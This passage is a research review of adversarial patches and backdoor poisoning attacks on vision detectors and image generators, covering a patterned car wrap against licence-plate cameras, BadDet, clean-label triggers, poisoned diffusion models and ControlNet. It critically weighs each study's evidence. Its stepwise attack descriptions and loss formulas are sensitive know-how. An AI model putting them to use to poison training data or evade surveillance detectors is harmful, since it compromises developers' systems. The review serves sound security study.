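An attacker may also lack photographs of the places where the patch has to work. In *Fake it till you break it*, Zarei, Ward and colleagues (2023) used the Unreal game engine to render pedestrians and vehicles, trained detectors on the rendered images and optimised patches against those detectors. They then applied the patches to real images and tested them on detectors trained on real data, including COCO and two collections of surveillance and drone footage, VIRAT and VisDrone.

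Such a patch has to work even though real photographs look different from rendered ones and the target detector has learned different features. If it does, the attacker needs neither the target's training data nor access to the camera's location. Zarei and colleagues argue that this would greatly widen the range of possible attacks and also let developers test defences in simulation.

D'Urso and colleagues optimised their patches on images closer to the test conditions, combining real signs with real backgrounds from the camera used in the test. The printed patches worked at close range but were weaker at longer distances. They report no digital test of the same patches, so it isn't clear whether printing and filming caused this weakness or whether it was there from the start.

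### The noRecognition car wrap

In August 2026, the security professional Bill Swearingen claimed to have fooled a type of surveillance camera already used on American streets. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern from his noRecognition project and drove it past a camera made by Flock, a company that sells licence-plate readers. The demonstration took place at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. The camera still recorded the car, but Swearingen says its software didn't detect a vehicle.

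Swearingen describes the pattern generator as a reinforcement learning model. It paints a pattern, tests it on detection software, and changes it if the software still recognises the object. By his count, it has run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. He does not describe the model as a GAN, and the high-contrast geometric design on the car is not meant to look like an ordinary picture.

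The project's own figures are more modest than the headline claim. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports the project's statement that its scores come from digital tests, with simulated printing and filming and full access to the models' weights. On a detector extracted from a real camera, the best pattern avoided detection in 148 of 240 cases, or 61.7%. The project has not shown that any single pattern works on all 11 models, and it has not published the Flock camera's alert logs. Centrum.cz noted that the public evidence for the physical claim consisted of one test on one camera, with no independent audit.

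Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes a September video by the YouTube channel Donut Media, which worked with Swearingen on the car. According to the article, the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen says the camera takes a picture only above 75% confidence, a figure that comes from him, not Flock. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered only the bodywork, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

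Windows help make a car recognizable, so covering them with any pattern might lower a detector's confidence. A suitable control would be the same car with its body and windows wrapped in plain vinyl, equivalent to the white square on the stop sign. Neither TechSpot nor Carscoops mentions such a test. The video is therefore some evidence that a fully wrapped car can get past one Flock camera, but much weaker evidence that the adversarial pattern was responsible.

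Swearingen also has a commercial interest in the result, because he sells clothing with his patterns through a crowdfunding campaign. The campaign had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. Centrum.cz reports that he keeps his strongest patterns secret because camera operators could use them to retrain their detectors. This also prevents other researchers from checking whether the patterns work.

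## Patches planted in a detector's training set

The printed patches on T-shirts, stop signs and cars were evasion attacks. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) instead poisoned the training data with a small chessboard pattern, and later experiments on detectors used squares of noise or colourful stickers. None of these triggers came from a GAN, so the results are evidence about planted patches in general, not about GAN patches.

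### BadDet's four goals

Chan and colleagues assumed an attacker who alters some of the images and labels in a dataset, publishes it, and has no influence over how the victim trains. They blended the chessboard into the images at half strength and trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on the altered data, with "person" as the target class. The attack has four versions, which differ in where the trigger goes and what happens to the labels. The last column gives the range of ASR over both detectors and two datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO.

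| Goal | Position of the trigger | Change to the labels | Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | Anywhere in the image | Add a "person" box around the trigger | 10% | 95–98% |
| Regional misclassification | Corner of each object that isn't a person | Rename those objects "person" | 30% | 59–88% |
| Global misclassification | Top-left corner of the image | Rename every object "person" | 30% | 47–76% |
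| Object disappearance | Corner of each person's box | Delete the "person" boxes | 20% | 55–80% |

ASR means something different for each goal. For generation, it is the share of triggers around which the detector draws a false "person" box. For both kinds of misclassification, it is the share of other objects whose class changes to "person". For disappearance, it is the share of people whose box vanishes or falls below 0.5 confidence.

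Generation is the easiest goal because the detector only has to treat the trigger as an object. A trigger of 9 × 9 pixels was enough, and the false boxes had an average confidence above 0.95. Disappearance is harder because the trigger has to stop the detector from detecting a person who is still visible. Global misclassification was the least successful overall, probably because the trigger sits in a corner, far from most of the objects it has to affect.

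In the disappearance test, Chan and colleagues also ran clean detectors on images of people with the trigger added, and the trigger hid fewer than 5% of them. This rules out that the trigger simply covered too much of the person. The damage was hard to see in mAP, the usual summary metric. The infected Faster R-CNN's AP for "person" fell from 76.6% on clean images to 27.1% on triggered ones, while its mAP over all 20 VOC classes fell only from 76.7% to 74.5%.

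The attacker needs enough examples. With "sheep" as the target class, the disappearance attack had an ASR of only 37.2%. Few images contain sheep, so the poisoning rate was 1%.

Chan and colleagues tested whether further training on clean data removes a backdoor by taking detectors infected on COCO and fine-tuning them on clean VOC images. The generation attack still succeeded 92% to 94% of the time and the disappearance attack 51% to 63%, but the success rates of both misclassification attacks fell below 20%. They attribute the drop to differences between the classes in the two datasets. For example, VOC's "tv" class includes laptops and monitors, whereas COCO's doesn't, so the detector had to relearn the features that the backdoor relied on.

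### Objects with two labels

*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in how these attacks are scored. A detector can draw two boxes around the same car, one labelled "person" and the other "car". Attack success rate (ASR) counts this as a success, even though the detector still reports the car.

They therefore added a second measure, the true detection rate, which is how often the detector still finds the object under its real class. They repeated BadDet's regional misclassification attack on COCO with three detectors. ASR was above 99% on each, but the true detection rate was 76% on FCOS, 58% on DINO and 45% on Faster R-CNN. An attacker who wanted a car to pass as a person would often fail in practice, because a system looking for cars would still find it.

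Their own attack suppresses the true class directly, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$P=\sum -\log\big[1-\sigma(z-\tau)\big]$$

The sum runs over predicted boxes that overlap an object with a trigger. Here *z* is the box's raw score for the object's real class, *τ* is a threshold, and *σ* is the sigmoid function, which converts a raw score into a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is close to zero when *z* is far below the threshold and keeps growing as *z* rises above it. With this penalty, ASR stayed above 97% and the true detection rate fell to between 1.5% and 3.2%.

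This requires an attacker who controls the training process, such as a company that trains models for others. Dunnett and colleagues report that data poisoning alone was unreliable, even when they substantially raised the poisoning rate of the older attacks.

They also note that most tests use a trigger of one size in one position, whereas a real trigger could appear anywhere on an object and at any distance. *DETOUR* (2026), which presents a more recent attack, also compares detector backdoors by whether they work from several viewing angles and at any position. Chan and colleagues moved the trigger to random positions and got similar results, but all their tests were digital. Dunnett and colleagues cite a 2024 study of traffic signs in which backdoors trained with digitally pasted triggers generalised poorly to physical triggers.

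### TNO's test on military vehicles

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested a modified version of BadDet at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They reasoned that an opponent could stick a physical patch on a tank much more easily than add invisible noise to the images in a well-protected military camera. They collected 1,456 public photographs of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and fine-tuned two pretrained detectors on them.

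The attack was global misclassification. In each poisoned image, they blended a colourful patch into the top-left corner and relabelled every object as a military truck. They tried nine patch sizes, from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, and defined attack success rate (ASR) as the share of patched test samples that the detector misclassified as a truck. F1, which combines precision and recall, measures performance on clean images.

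| Detector | Poisoning rate | ASR over nine patch sizes | Patch size with the best ASR | F1 on clean images at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 15 × 15 | 80.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 50 × 50 | 71.5% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 30 × 30 | 87.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 10 × 10 | 79.9% |
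| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 35 × 35 | 69.1% |

With 30% of the training data poisoned, the best attack success rate on YOLOv3 was 28.9%. Chan and colleagues, who tested attacks with the same goal, reported 48.5% on COCO and 75.7% on VOC. Poisoning 40% of the data raised the success rate to 52.2%, but F1 on clean images fell from 94.2% to 71.5%. A developer who tested the detector on correctly labelled images would probably notice that drop.

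The patch may not have caused even these errors. Liezenga and colleagues found that the detectors also misclassified many vehicles as trucks in clean images, often at a rate similar to or higher than the rate in patched ones. Suppose a detector misclassifies 45 of 100 patched tanks as trucks, an ASR of 45%. If it also misclassifies 43 of the same tanks as trucks without the patch, the patch has raised that rate by only two percentage points.

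The labels alone could produce this pattern. At a poisoning rate of 40%, about four in ten tanks in the training set are labeled "military truck". A detector that ignored the patch would still learn that many tank-like vehicles are trucks, and would make the same mistake on any tank, with or without a patch. A detector trained on the same wrong labels without patches would be a useful control, but Liezenga and colleagues don't report one.

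Their other results also point to the labels. ASR rose steeply with the poisoning rate but showed no clear trend with patch size, even though the largest patch had 25 times the area of the smallest. For YOLOv10 at 20% and 30% poisoning, the patch size with the highest ASR also had the lowest F1 on clean images, as expected if general confusion caused both. The 52.2% result is an exception, and the best candidate for a real effect of the patch, because that detector had the second-highest F1 of the nine trained at the same poisoning rate.

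The lack of a trend with patch size is weaker evidence than it seems, since Chan and colleagues got decent results for regional misclassification with a trigger of only 5 × 5 pixels. Liezenga and colleagues' doubts are still well founded overall, because their test shows that heavy mislabelling damages a small military detector, but not that the detector learned to respond to a patch.

The results don't apply to BadDet's other goals. Liezenga and colleagues did not test disappearance, which would probably matter more to someone hiding a tank. Their detectors were trained on only 1,456 images, so they had far fewer examples to learn the link between patch and label from than detectors trained on COCO.

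### How the label changes the effect of a patch

Suppose that a training image shows a person wearing an evasion patch, and that the detector gives the best box around them an objectness of *p* = 0.2. Many detectors train this score with cross-entropy:

$$L=-\big[y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\big],\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=p-y$$

Here *y* is 1 if the label contains a box for the person and 0 if it doesn't, and *s* is the raw score before the sigmoid function converts it to *p*. An objectness of 0.2 corresponds to a raw score of about −1.39.

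If the box is in the label, the gradient is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Training moves against the gradient, so with a step size of 1 the raw score rises to −0.59 and the objectness to 0.36. If someone has deleted the box, the gradient is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, the raw score falls to −1.59 and the objectness to 0.17. (Real training changes the network's weights rather than the score itself, but the direction is the same.)

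With the box kept, the image therefore works as adversarial training and may harden the detector against the patch.

A result from image classification seems to contradict this. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) added a faint adversarial pattern to every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and kept the correct labels. A classifier trained on these images was 6.25% accurate on clean images, below the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 94.56% after ordinary training and 90.52% after training on images with random noise of the same strength.

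Fowl and colleagues argue that an adversarial pattern contains real features of the wrong class. If the pattern makes an existing classifier label a picture of a dog as a cat, the picture contains features that classifiers associate with cats. A new classifier trained on that picture with the label "dog" learns to associate those features with dogs, and then misclassifies real cats as dogs. To test this, they relabelled each altered image with the class that the pattern imitated. Accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, even though the new labels looked wrong to humans.

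This is unlikely to happen with a few patched images in a large dataset. When Fowl and colleagues left half of the CIFAR-10 images clean, the classifier's accuracy was 92.20%, compared with 92.48% for one trained on the clean half alone, so the altered images were useless for training but did almost no harm. They also used fixed patterns, while adversarial training recalculates its patterns as the model changes, so the model can't simply memorise them. They tested only classifiers, with faint patterns over the whole image instead of patches, so it's still unclear how much a detector would gain or lose from correctly labelled evasion patches.

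### Backdoors with correct labels

Anyone who compares an image with its label can see that a box has been deleted or an object renamed. Liezenga and colleagues warn that attacks with correct labels would be a much greater danger if they spread from classifiers to detectors. Cheng, Hu and Cheng had already built such an attack against detectors, using visible triggers, in *Attacking by Aligning* (2023).

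The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes clean-label attacks as subtly interfering with the features a model learns, since the labels don't falsely link the trigger to a class. These attacks are easier against detectors, which treat everything outside the labelled boxes as background and learn to give it an objectness of 0. An attacker can therefore place a trigger in the background, where the correct label is no box.

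To make a detector miss objects, Cheng and colleagues scattered five copies of a trigger, a small square of noise, over the background of each poisoned training image, without touching any labelled object. The detector learned to associate the trigger with background, and at test time they put it in the middle of an object. To make the detector report objects that weren't there, they put the trigger in the centre of every hair dryer in the training set, which affected only 0.16% of the images, and then placed it in the background of test images.

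The table gives ASR in per cent. For disappearance attacks, ASR is the share of correctly detected objects that the detector misses once they carry the trigger. For generation attacks, it is the share of triggers around which the detector draws a "hair dryer" box. The figures in brackets are for clean detectors shown the same triggers.

| Detector | Poisoning rate for disappearance | Disappearance | Generation |
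|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5 (6.6) | 99.1 (0) |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9 (2.5) | 96.3 (0) |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7 (1.6) | 94.2 (0) |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0 (2.5) | 91.9 (0.4) |

The controls make this much stronger evidence of a backdoor than the TNO test. The triggers had very little effect on clean detectors, and the infected detectors lost less than one point of mAP on clean images. Cheng and colleagues also required each object to be at least five times the trigger's width and height, so the result can't be due to the trigger covering the object.

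The disappearance attack on DETR and Faster R-CNN used triggers in every training image, which few attackers could arrange. YOLOv3 was more vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 92.6% when 5% of the images contained triggers and 43.9% when 1% did.

Dunnett and colleagues were less successful when they repeated the disappearance attack. With triggers that grew and shrank with the object, ASR was 32% to 38% on three detectors, including 38% on Faster R-CNN. Varying the size of the background triggers during training as well raised ASR to 55% to 80%. A real patch looks smaller as it moves away from the camera, so these figures are probably closer to what an attacker could expect.

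Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that correct labels may not always harden a detector. If an evasion patch appears in the training set only on people's clothing, every patch marks a person. The detector could learn to find people despite the patch, but it could also learn that the patch means "person" and report one wherever someone sticks the patch on a wall. If the patch appears mostly on walls and posters, with correct labels, the detector could learn that it means background and miss people who wear it. Including images of the patch in both places would make both shortcuts less useful. None of these experiments tested evasion patches this way, but the generation and disappearance attacks work by the same two shortcuts.

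The more recent *Mirage* (2026) plants a clean-label backdoor in detectors that use LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the shape of a scene in three dimensions. The backdoor makes the detector assign an object to a class the attacker chooses. A picture printed on a T-shirt hardly changes the shape that LiDAR measures, so the attack is not evidence about printed GAN patches.

### What a GAN could add

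A backdoor trigger needs no optimisation, so it isn't obvious what a GAN would add. When Chan and colleagues replaced their chessboard trigger with pictures of a watermelon, the sun or a Pokéball, the results were almost the same, so an attacker who wants an innocent-looking trigger can use an ordinary picture.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, calculated a trigger from a formula, without a generator, a substitute model or any training data. On CIFAR-10, they altered only 20 images, or 0.04% of the training set, without changing their labels, and reached an attack success rate of 95.72%. They tested the attack only on classifiers.

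A trigger that already fools the detector may be a disadvantage when the attacker deletes boxes. In the example above, the patched person had an objectness of 0.2, so deleting the box produced a gradient of 0.2. A person with an ordinary sticker might score 0.9, and deleting their box would produce a gradient of 0.9, so the detector would learn more from each sticker image. This follows from the loss function, not an experiment, and it applies only if the patch also fools the new detector during training.

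There is one kind of attack in which a GAN clearly helps. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, consider a dishonest annotator who can change labels but not images. The trigger must therefore be something that some of the photographs already contain, such as a particular background colour. They find it with a network called C-InfoGAN, in three stages:

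1. The generator takes a real image, its class and a switch *c*, which is 0 or 1, and produces a new version of the image. A discriminator keeps the result realistic, while a third network, the recogniser, tries to work out the value of *c* from the new image.
2. The recogniser scores every real training image by how strongly it shows the feature that goes with *c* = 1. The attacker changes the labels of the highest-scoring images to the target class.
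3. To attack the finished model, the attacker passes a new image through the generator with *c* = 1, which adds the feature.

The training loss combines the usual GAN loss with a term for the recogniser:

$$L=L_{\text{GAN}}+\lambda L_{\text{info}},\qquad L_{\text{info}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c\mid G(x,c))\big]$$

where *Q* is the probability that the recogniser gives to the correct value of *c*. The second term is low when the two versions of an image are easy to tell apart, so the generator settles on a feature that the victim's model will also find easy to learn. Giving the networks the image's class discourages them from choosing a feature that the model needs for its normal task.

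Across six datasets, the attack had an average success rate of 92.1% with wrong labels on 0.5% of the images, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.6 points. An older method needed wrong labels on 10% of the images to reach a success rate of 50.9%, and it lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. At a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, ASR was 100% with the full system. It fell to 42.9% when they removed the recogniser's term and relabelled the darkest images instead. Without the discriminator, ASR was only 8.97%, because the generator had learned to fool the recogniser with an adversarial pattern. An annotator can't add such a pattern to the photographs, so the victim's model never learns to associate it with the target class. In this setting, the GAN is useful because it finds features that already occur in the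 data.

Unlike a printed patch, C-InfoGAN's trigger can change the whole image, so the attacker has to run the generator on a picture before the victim's model receives it. With a surveillance camera, this would mean breaking into the video feed. Xu and colleagues tested their attack on classification, regression and segmentation (assigning a class to each pixel), but not on object detection.

Fooling an existing model can still help an attacker get wrongly labelled images past an automatic check. *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* describes an attack in which a compromised image generator produces, for example, pictures of dogs that contain a trigger and carry the label "cat". A user might check the labels with a separate vision-language model. Only 0.50% of the pictures with a plain trigger passed this check, compared with 97.22% of those with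 a trigger optimised to make a different model predict the target class. After this filtering, the attack success rate on the model trained on the pictures was 3.36% with the plain trigger and 99.76% with the optimised one. The generator was a diffusion model, not a GAN, and the models trained on its pictures were all classifiers, not object detectors.

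## Synthetic data from compromised generators

In *BadDet* and similar experiments, the attacker puts triggers directly into a detector's training set. Even if a developer who trains on synthetic images never uses a dataset that an attacker has altered, a patch can still enter the training data while the images are being rendered, labeled or generated. This could happen in at least four ways. Researchers have tested two of them, and only on classifiers.

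| How the patch gets in | Effect on the labels | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds it to a texture or photograph that a program uses to build the images | They stay correct unless the attacker also changes them | Reasoned, not tested |
| A detector that labels the images misses people who wear the patch | Boxes are missing, although nobody tampered with them | Reasoned, not tested |
| A generator learns it from its own training images | They may be right or wrong | Tested on classifiers |
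| An attacker plants it in a generator and publishes the model | They can stay correct | Tested on classifiers |

### Patched textures and source photographs

A program that renders or composites images uses the same material many times, so one altered file can affect a large part of a dataset. Suppose a program renders street scenes with four people in each, and picks every shirt at random from 50 textures, one of which contains an adversarial patch. The share of images with at least one patched shirt is

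$$1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^4\approx 7.8\%$$

Composites have the same weakness. D'Urso and colleagues' program reused photographs of rare traffic signs to balance the classes, so a patch on one of those signs would have appeared in many of their images.

Correct labels limit the damage. The renderer draws each box from the position where it placed the person, so the label is right even if the shirt would fool a detector. Training on these images would therefore mostly act as adversarial training.

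An attacker would probably do better with a poster or wall texture. Cheng and colleagues' background triggers worked well on YOLOv3 when only 5% of the training images contained them, and a single wall texture could easily appear in that share of rendered scenes. However, those triggers were flat squares of noise pasted into photographs, while a renderer would tilt, shade and shrink the poster. Nobody seems to have tested whether the attack still works after those changes.

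### Labels from a detector that the patch fools

A text-to-image model returns a picture without bounding boxes, so the developer has to draw them by hand or run an existing detector, as with new camera footage. If a patch hides someone from the labelling detector, the new training set will contain a visible person with no box.

Hu and colleagues' T-shirt tests give a rough idea of how many labels could be missing. If a developer labelled that footage with YOLOv4-tiny, 76% of the laboratory examples and 56% of the balcony examples would have no bounding box.

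The effect on the new detector depends on the share of wearers who do have a box, *q*. If the detector can't tell the labelled wearers from the unlabelled ones, it gives them all the same objectness *p*, and its average cross-entropy loss is

$$L(p)=-\big[q\log p+(1-q)\log(1-p)\big],\qquad \frac{dL}{dp}=\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The loss is lowest at *p* = *q*, so training pushes the objectness towards 0.24 for the laboratory footage and 0.44 for the balcony footage. With a threshold of 0.4, the new detector would miss every wearer in the laboratory, where the old one missed 76%, and find every wearer on the balcony, where the old one missed 56%. Automatic labelling could therefore increase the effect of a strong patch and reduce that of a weak one.

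This is a simplified calculation, not an experiment. A real detector might learn the conditions in which the labelling detector fails, such as when the wearer faces the camera, and then copy that detector's mistakes instead of exaggerating them.

The attack would also work only if enough patched people appeared in the images and the patch fooled the detector that the developer uses for labelling. That detector would probably be large and accurate, and GAN patches often transfer badly between detectors. Human review would also help the developer, as long as the reviewer looks at the whole image, because checking only the boxes that the detector drew would not reveal the people it missed.

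A fooled detector could also label an object with the wrong class. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) describes a printed patch that makes YOLO assign a car to a different class while still drawing a box around it. A new detector trained on such labels would get the same kind of data as in BadDet's regional misclassification attack, in which the attacker changes the objects' labels by hand.

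The nearest test of this idea comes from classification. In *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*, optimised triggers got mislabelled images past an automatic check by a vision-language model. The labels were wrong from the start, though, and the triggers only kept the model from catching them. No published experiment appears to have trained an object detector on labels that a patch corrupted.

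### Generators that learn a patch from their training images

Image generators usually learn from very large collections of pictures, many from the web. Hershkovitz cites manipulations of Wikipedia and LAION, a web-scale image collection, as evidence that small changes to popular sources can enter large training sets. A generator trained on patched pictures might leave the patch out, reproduce it, or produce more of it.

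Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, tested this with diffusion models. They added a trigger to pictures from several classes and replaced the captions with one naming a target class, such as "A photo of a garbage truck". They then trained the models normally. Earlier attacks on diffusion models had also changed the training objective, and some had changed the sampling process. Such changes are harder to arrange than adding pictures to a dataset.

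With 10% of the pictures in ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, poisoned in this way, Stable Diffusion generated 1,000 pictures from requests for a garbage truck. Of these, 54% contained the trigger but no garbage truck, 19.4% contained both, and 26.1% were normal. The trigger therefore appeared in 73.4% of the pictures.

Pan and colleagues call this "trigger amplification", but the increase is smaller than comparing 73.4% with the 10% poisoning rate suggests. All the poisoned pictures had the garbage-truck caption, so if the ten classes were equally large, about half of the training pictures with that caption already contained the trigger. The 73.4% should therefore be compared with roughly 50%.

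The garbage trucks with triggers are more surprising, because the attacker had never put the trigger on a garbage truck and the model combined the two on its own. A generator could, in the same way, put a patch on objects or in scenes that the attacker never photographed.

Pan and colleagues also found that a higher guidance weight, which makes the model follow the prompt more closely, produced more triggers. When they poisoned pictures that appear several times in the training set, the model copied those pictures more closely and generated more images that didn't match the prompt.

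They then trained classifiers on the generated pictures and compared them with classifiers trained directly on the poisoned photographs. The table gives ASR in its usual sense for classifiers, the percentage of test images with the trigger that the classifier assigns to the target class. Caltech15 is a second collection, with 15 classes. BadNets-1 and BadNets-2 each add a pattern to the image, while WaNet warps it slightly.

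| Dataset and trigger | 1% poisoned, photographs | 1% poisoned, generated | 5% poisoned, photographs | 5% poisoned, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, BadNets-1 | 87.1 | 0.7 | 99.4 | 55.6 |
| ImageNette, BadNets-2 | 64.6 | 1.4 | 96.3 | 10.4 |
| ImageNette, WaNet | 95.7 | 1.7 | 99.8 | 3.4 |
| Caltech15, BadNets-1 | 95.5 | 1.3 | 99.8 | 9.6 |
| Caltech15, BadNets-2 | 83.0 | 47.7 | 95.9 | 64.8 |
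| Caltech15, WaNet | 90.0 | 29.6 | 99.8 | 52.4 |

The attack success rate was lower with generated pictures in every case. At a low poisoning rate, most of the generated pictures with a trigger show the object named in the prompt, so the generator has in effect corrected the wrong labels. At poisoning rates of 5% and above, more of them show the wrong object, and the backdoor reappears.

Pan and colleagues conclude that a poisoned diffusion model can help clean a dataset. Their statement that the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 2% at a poisoning rate of 1% holds for four of the six rows, but two of the Caltech15 backdoors still worked 30% to 48% of the time. They describe the loss of accuracy as slight, but on Caltech15, accuracy on clean images fell from almost 100% to between 87% and 91%, which most developers would consider a large loss.

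### Data-Chain Backdoor

An attacker who trains the generator can choose a trigger that survives the process. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) was an early attack in which the generator itself misbehaves when it receives a trigger. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, aimed at the models that other people later train on a generator's pictures. Their attack works as follows:

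1. The attacker chooses a target class, such as "golf ball", adds a trigger to its training pictures and leaves every label correct. They train a diffusion model on this data and publish it.
2. A developer downloads the model and generates pictures of every class with ordinary prompts. Only the golf balls contain the trigger.
3. The developer mixes these pictures with real photographs and trains a classifier, which learns to associate the trigger with golf balls.
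4. The attacker adds the trigger to a picture of something else, and the classifier labels it "golf ball".

The developer won't find any wrong labels, because the pictures do show golf balls. Hershkovitz lists shared models as a common way for poison to spread, since people reuse them without being able to inspect their training data.

Lu and colleagues first tested the attack on CIFAR-10, mixing real and generated images in equal numbers. The target class is a tenth of the generated half, so the poisoning rate is 5% if every generated image of that class contains the trigger. In a second test, they added the trigger to only half of the target-class images used to train the generator, which gives a nominal rate of 2.5%.

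The table compares the ASR of classifiers trained on these pictures with that of a conventional attack, which adds the trigger directly to real training photographs at the same rate. ASR means the same as in Pan and colleagues' tests. SIG is a faint pattern of stripes across the whole image, and the other triggers are mostly fainter or more detailed. The last column gives the clean-image accuracy of classifiers trained with the compromised generator at 5%.

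| Trigger | 5%, direct | 5%, through the generator | 2.5%, direct | 2.5%, through the generator | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8 | 99.6 | 91.4 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| LC | 67.3 | 72.2 | 36.2 | 14.1 | 94.4 |
| Narcissus | 98.8 | 63.3 | 97.9 | 58.6 | 94.2 |
| COMBAT | 97.7 | 75.0 | 93.3 | 63.5 | 94.3 |
| U-COMBAT | 97.7 | 79.8 | 93.3 | 65.2 | 94.2 |

Clean accuracy would not have revealed the attack. A classifier trained only on real photographs reached 93.8%, and one also trained on images from a clean generator reached 94.5%. A developer who used the compromised generator would also see a small improvement and have no reason to investigate further.

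Lu and colleagues call the attack comparable to a conventional one. This is true of SIG and LC at 5%, but Narcissus lost 35 percentage points when passed through the generator. At 2.5%, all five triggers were less effective than in the conventional attack. The generator was then trained on target-class pictures both with and without the trigger, and it reproduced the trigger less consistently. The comparison also slightly favours the generator, because its training set is twice as large and so contains twice as many poisoned pictures at the same rate.

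Training a generator from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which took about an hour. Plain fine-tuning on pictures with the COMBAT trigger gave an ASR of only 2.5%. Stable Diffusion's image compression removes much of the fine detail that makes up the trigger, and the denoising steps tend to smooth away the rest.

They made three changes. The first was a trigger that still works after blurring. A small network designs the trigger, *δ*, and its training loss counts both the original and a blurred copy:

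$$L=L_{\text{atk}}(x+\delta,\,y')+\beta\,L_{\text{atk}}(x+G_\sigma*\delta,\,y')$$

Here *y′* is the target class, *L*ₐₜₖ is low when a classifier assigns the altered image to that class, and *G_σ* is the blur. They also averaged the network's output over many pictures, because the generator can memorise one fixed pattern more easily than a different one for each picture.

The second change penalised the generator for treating clean and triggered pictures too similarly during denoising. The third trained it to keep producing normal pictures of the other classes.

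The attack success rate rose to 46.5% with all three changes. It was 26.4% without the blur-resistant trigger, 38.7% without the penalty and only 0.2% without the protection for other classes. In that last case, the trigger appeared in pictures of every class, so a classifier could not use it to tell the classes apart.

These tests used ImageNet-10, a set of larger pictures in ten classes. With the SIG trigger, ASR was 75.6% for the direct attack, 66.8% for a generator trained from scratch and 63.7% for fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. With U-COMBAT, the blur-resistant version of COMBAT, the corresponding rates were 74.5%, 51.6% and 46.5%. Accuracy on clean pictures was between 84% and 86% with the compromised generators, compared with 82.4% for real photographs alone.

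The fine-tuning results make the attack look a little more effective than it is, because Lu and colleagues used stronger triggers to test the finished classifiers than to poison the generator. They call the difference slight, but they raised the strength of the COMBAT trigger from 10/255 to 25/255.

The backdoor also spread when real photographs were scarce. In one test, the training set had five real and 800 generated pictures per class, so more than 99% of it came from the compromised generator. The generated pictures raised accuracy by over ten points, and the attack still worked. People with few photographs of their own gain the most from a generator, but they also have the least clean data to dilute any poisoned pictures it produces.

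All the later models were classifiers. To train an object detector, the developer would also need bounding boxes, and could get them from a detector that the patch fools. The compromised generator and the fooled detector could then reinforce each other's effects, though this combination is untested.

A printed GAN patch differs from Lu and colleagues' triggers in ways that could help or hurt the attacker. It is large and fairly smooth, so it should survive compression better than faint noise. However, a generator that has learned "a person with a dog on their shirt" may draw a slightly different dog each time. These new dogs might not fool an existing detector, because the original patch depended on exact colours and shapes. They could still work as a trigger in a new detector, which would learn the dogs in its training data.

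### A backdoor in ControlNet

ControlNet is an add-on that makes a diffusion model follow the layout of an existing image, often using a map of the image's edges. Many people download ControlNets that others have fine-tuned, which gives an attacker another component to compromise.

In a 2025 attack, researchers paired pictures containing a visual trigger with a fixed NSFW image and recalculated the edge maps to match. Poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning data gave an ASR of 90% to 98%, and poisoning 5% strengthened the backdoor. The attack succeeds when the generator produces the attacker's image from an input containing the trigger. The researchers did not train a later model on the generator's output, so these rates are not comparable with the ASR of the classifiers in *Data-Chain Backdoor*.

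The attack was also less reliable for Stable Diffusion v2 on pictures of faces. When the researchers varied the trigger's strength, an automatic content classifier's average score for these images levelled off at about 0.7, while the other combinations of model and image type came close to 1. The trigger was almost invisible at low strength, but the attack's success rose sharply at around the strength where people could start to see it.

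Someone generating street scenes would quickly notice an unsafe image among them. A subtler change could do more harm. ControlNet keeps the original photograph's layout, so a developer can reuse its bounding boxes. If a compromised ControlNet added a pedestrian to an empty pavement whenever the trigger was present, the reused labels would have no box for that person, and a detector trained on the result would learn to ignore a visible pedestrian. The experiment shows that a trigger can control the generated image, but nobody appears to have tried this attack.

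### Whether a GAN removes poison or passes it on

In theory, a perfectly trained GAN reproduces the distribution of its training data, so a patch found in 5% of the training images should appear in 5% of the generated images.

Real GANs often don't achieve this. The generator's part of the objective depends only on the images it makes. If it never makes one with a patch, it gets no direct signal that patches are missing, so a rare patch can disappear. A GAN can also collapse into producing only a few kinds of image, and if one of them contains the patch, the patch becomes more common.

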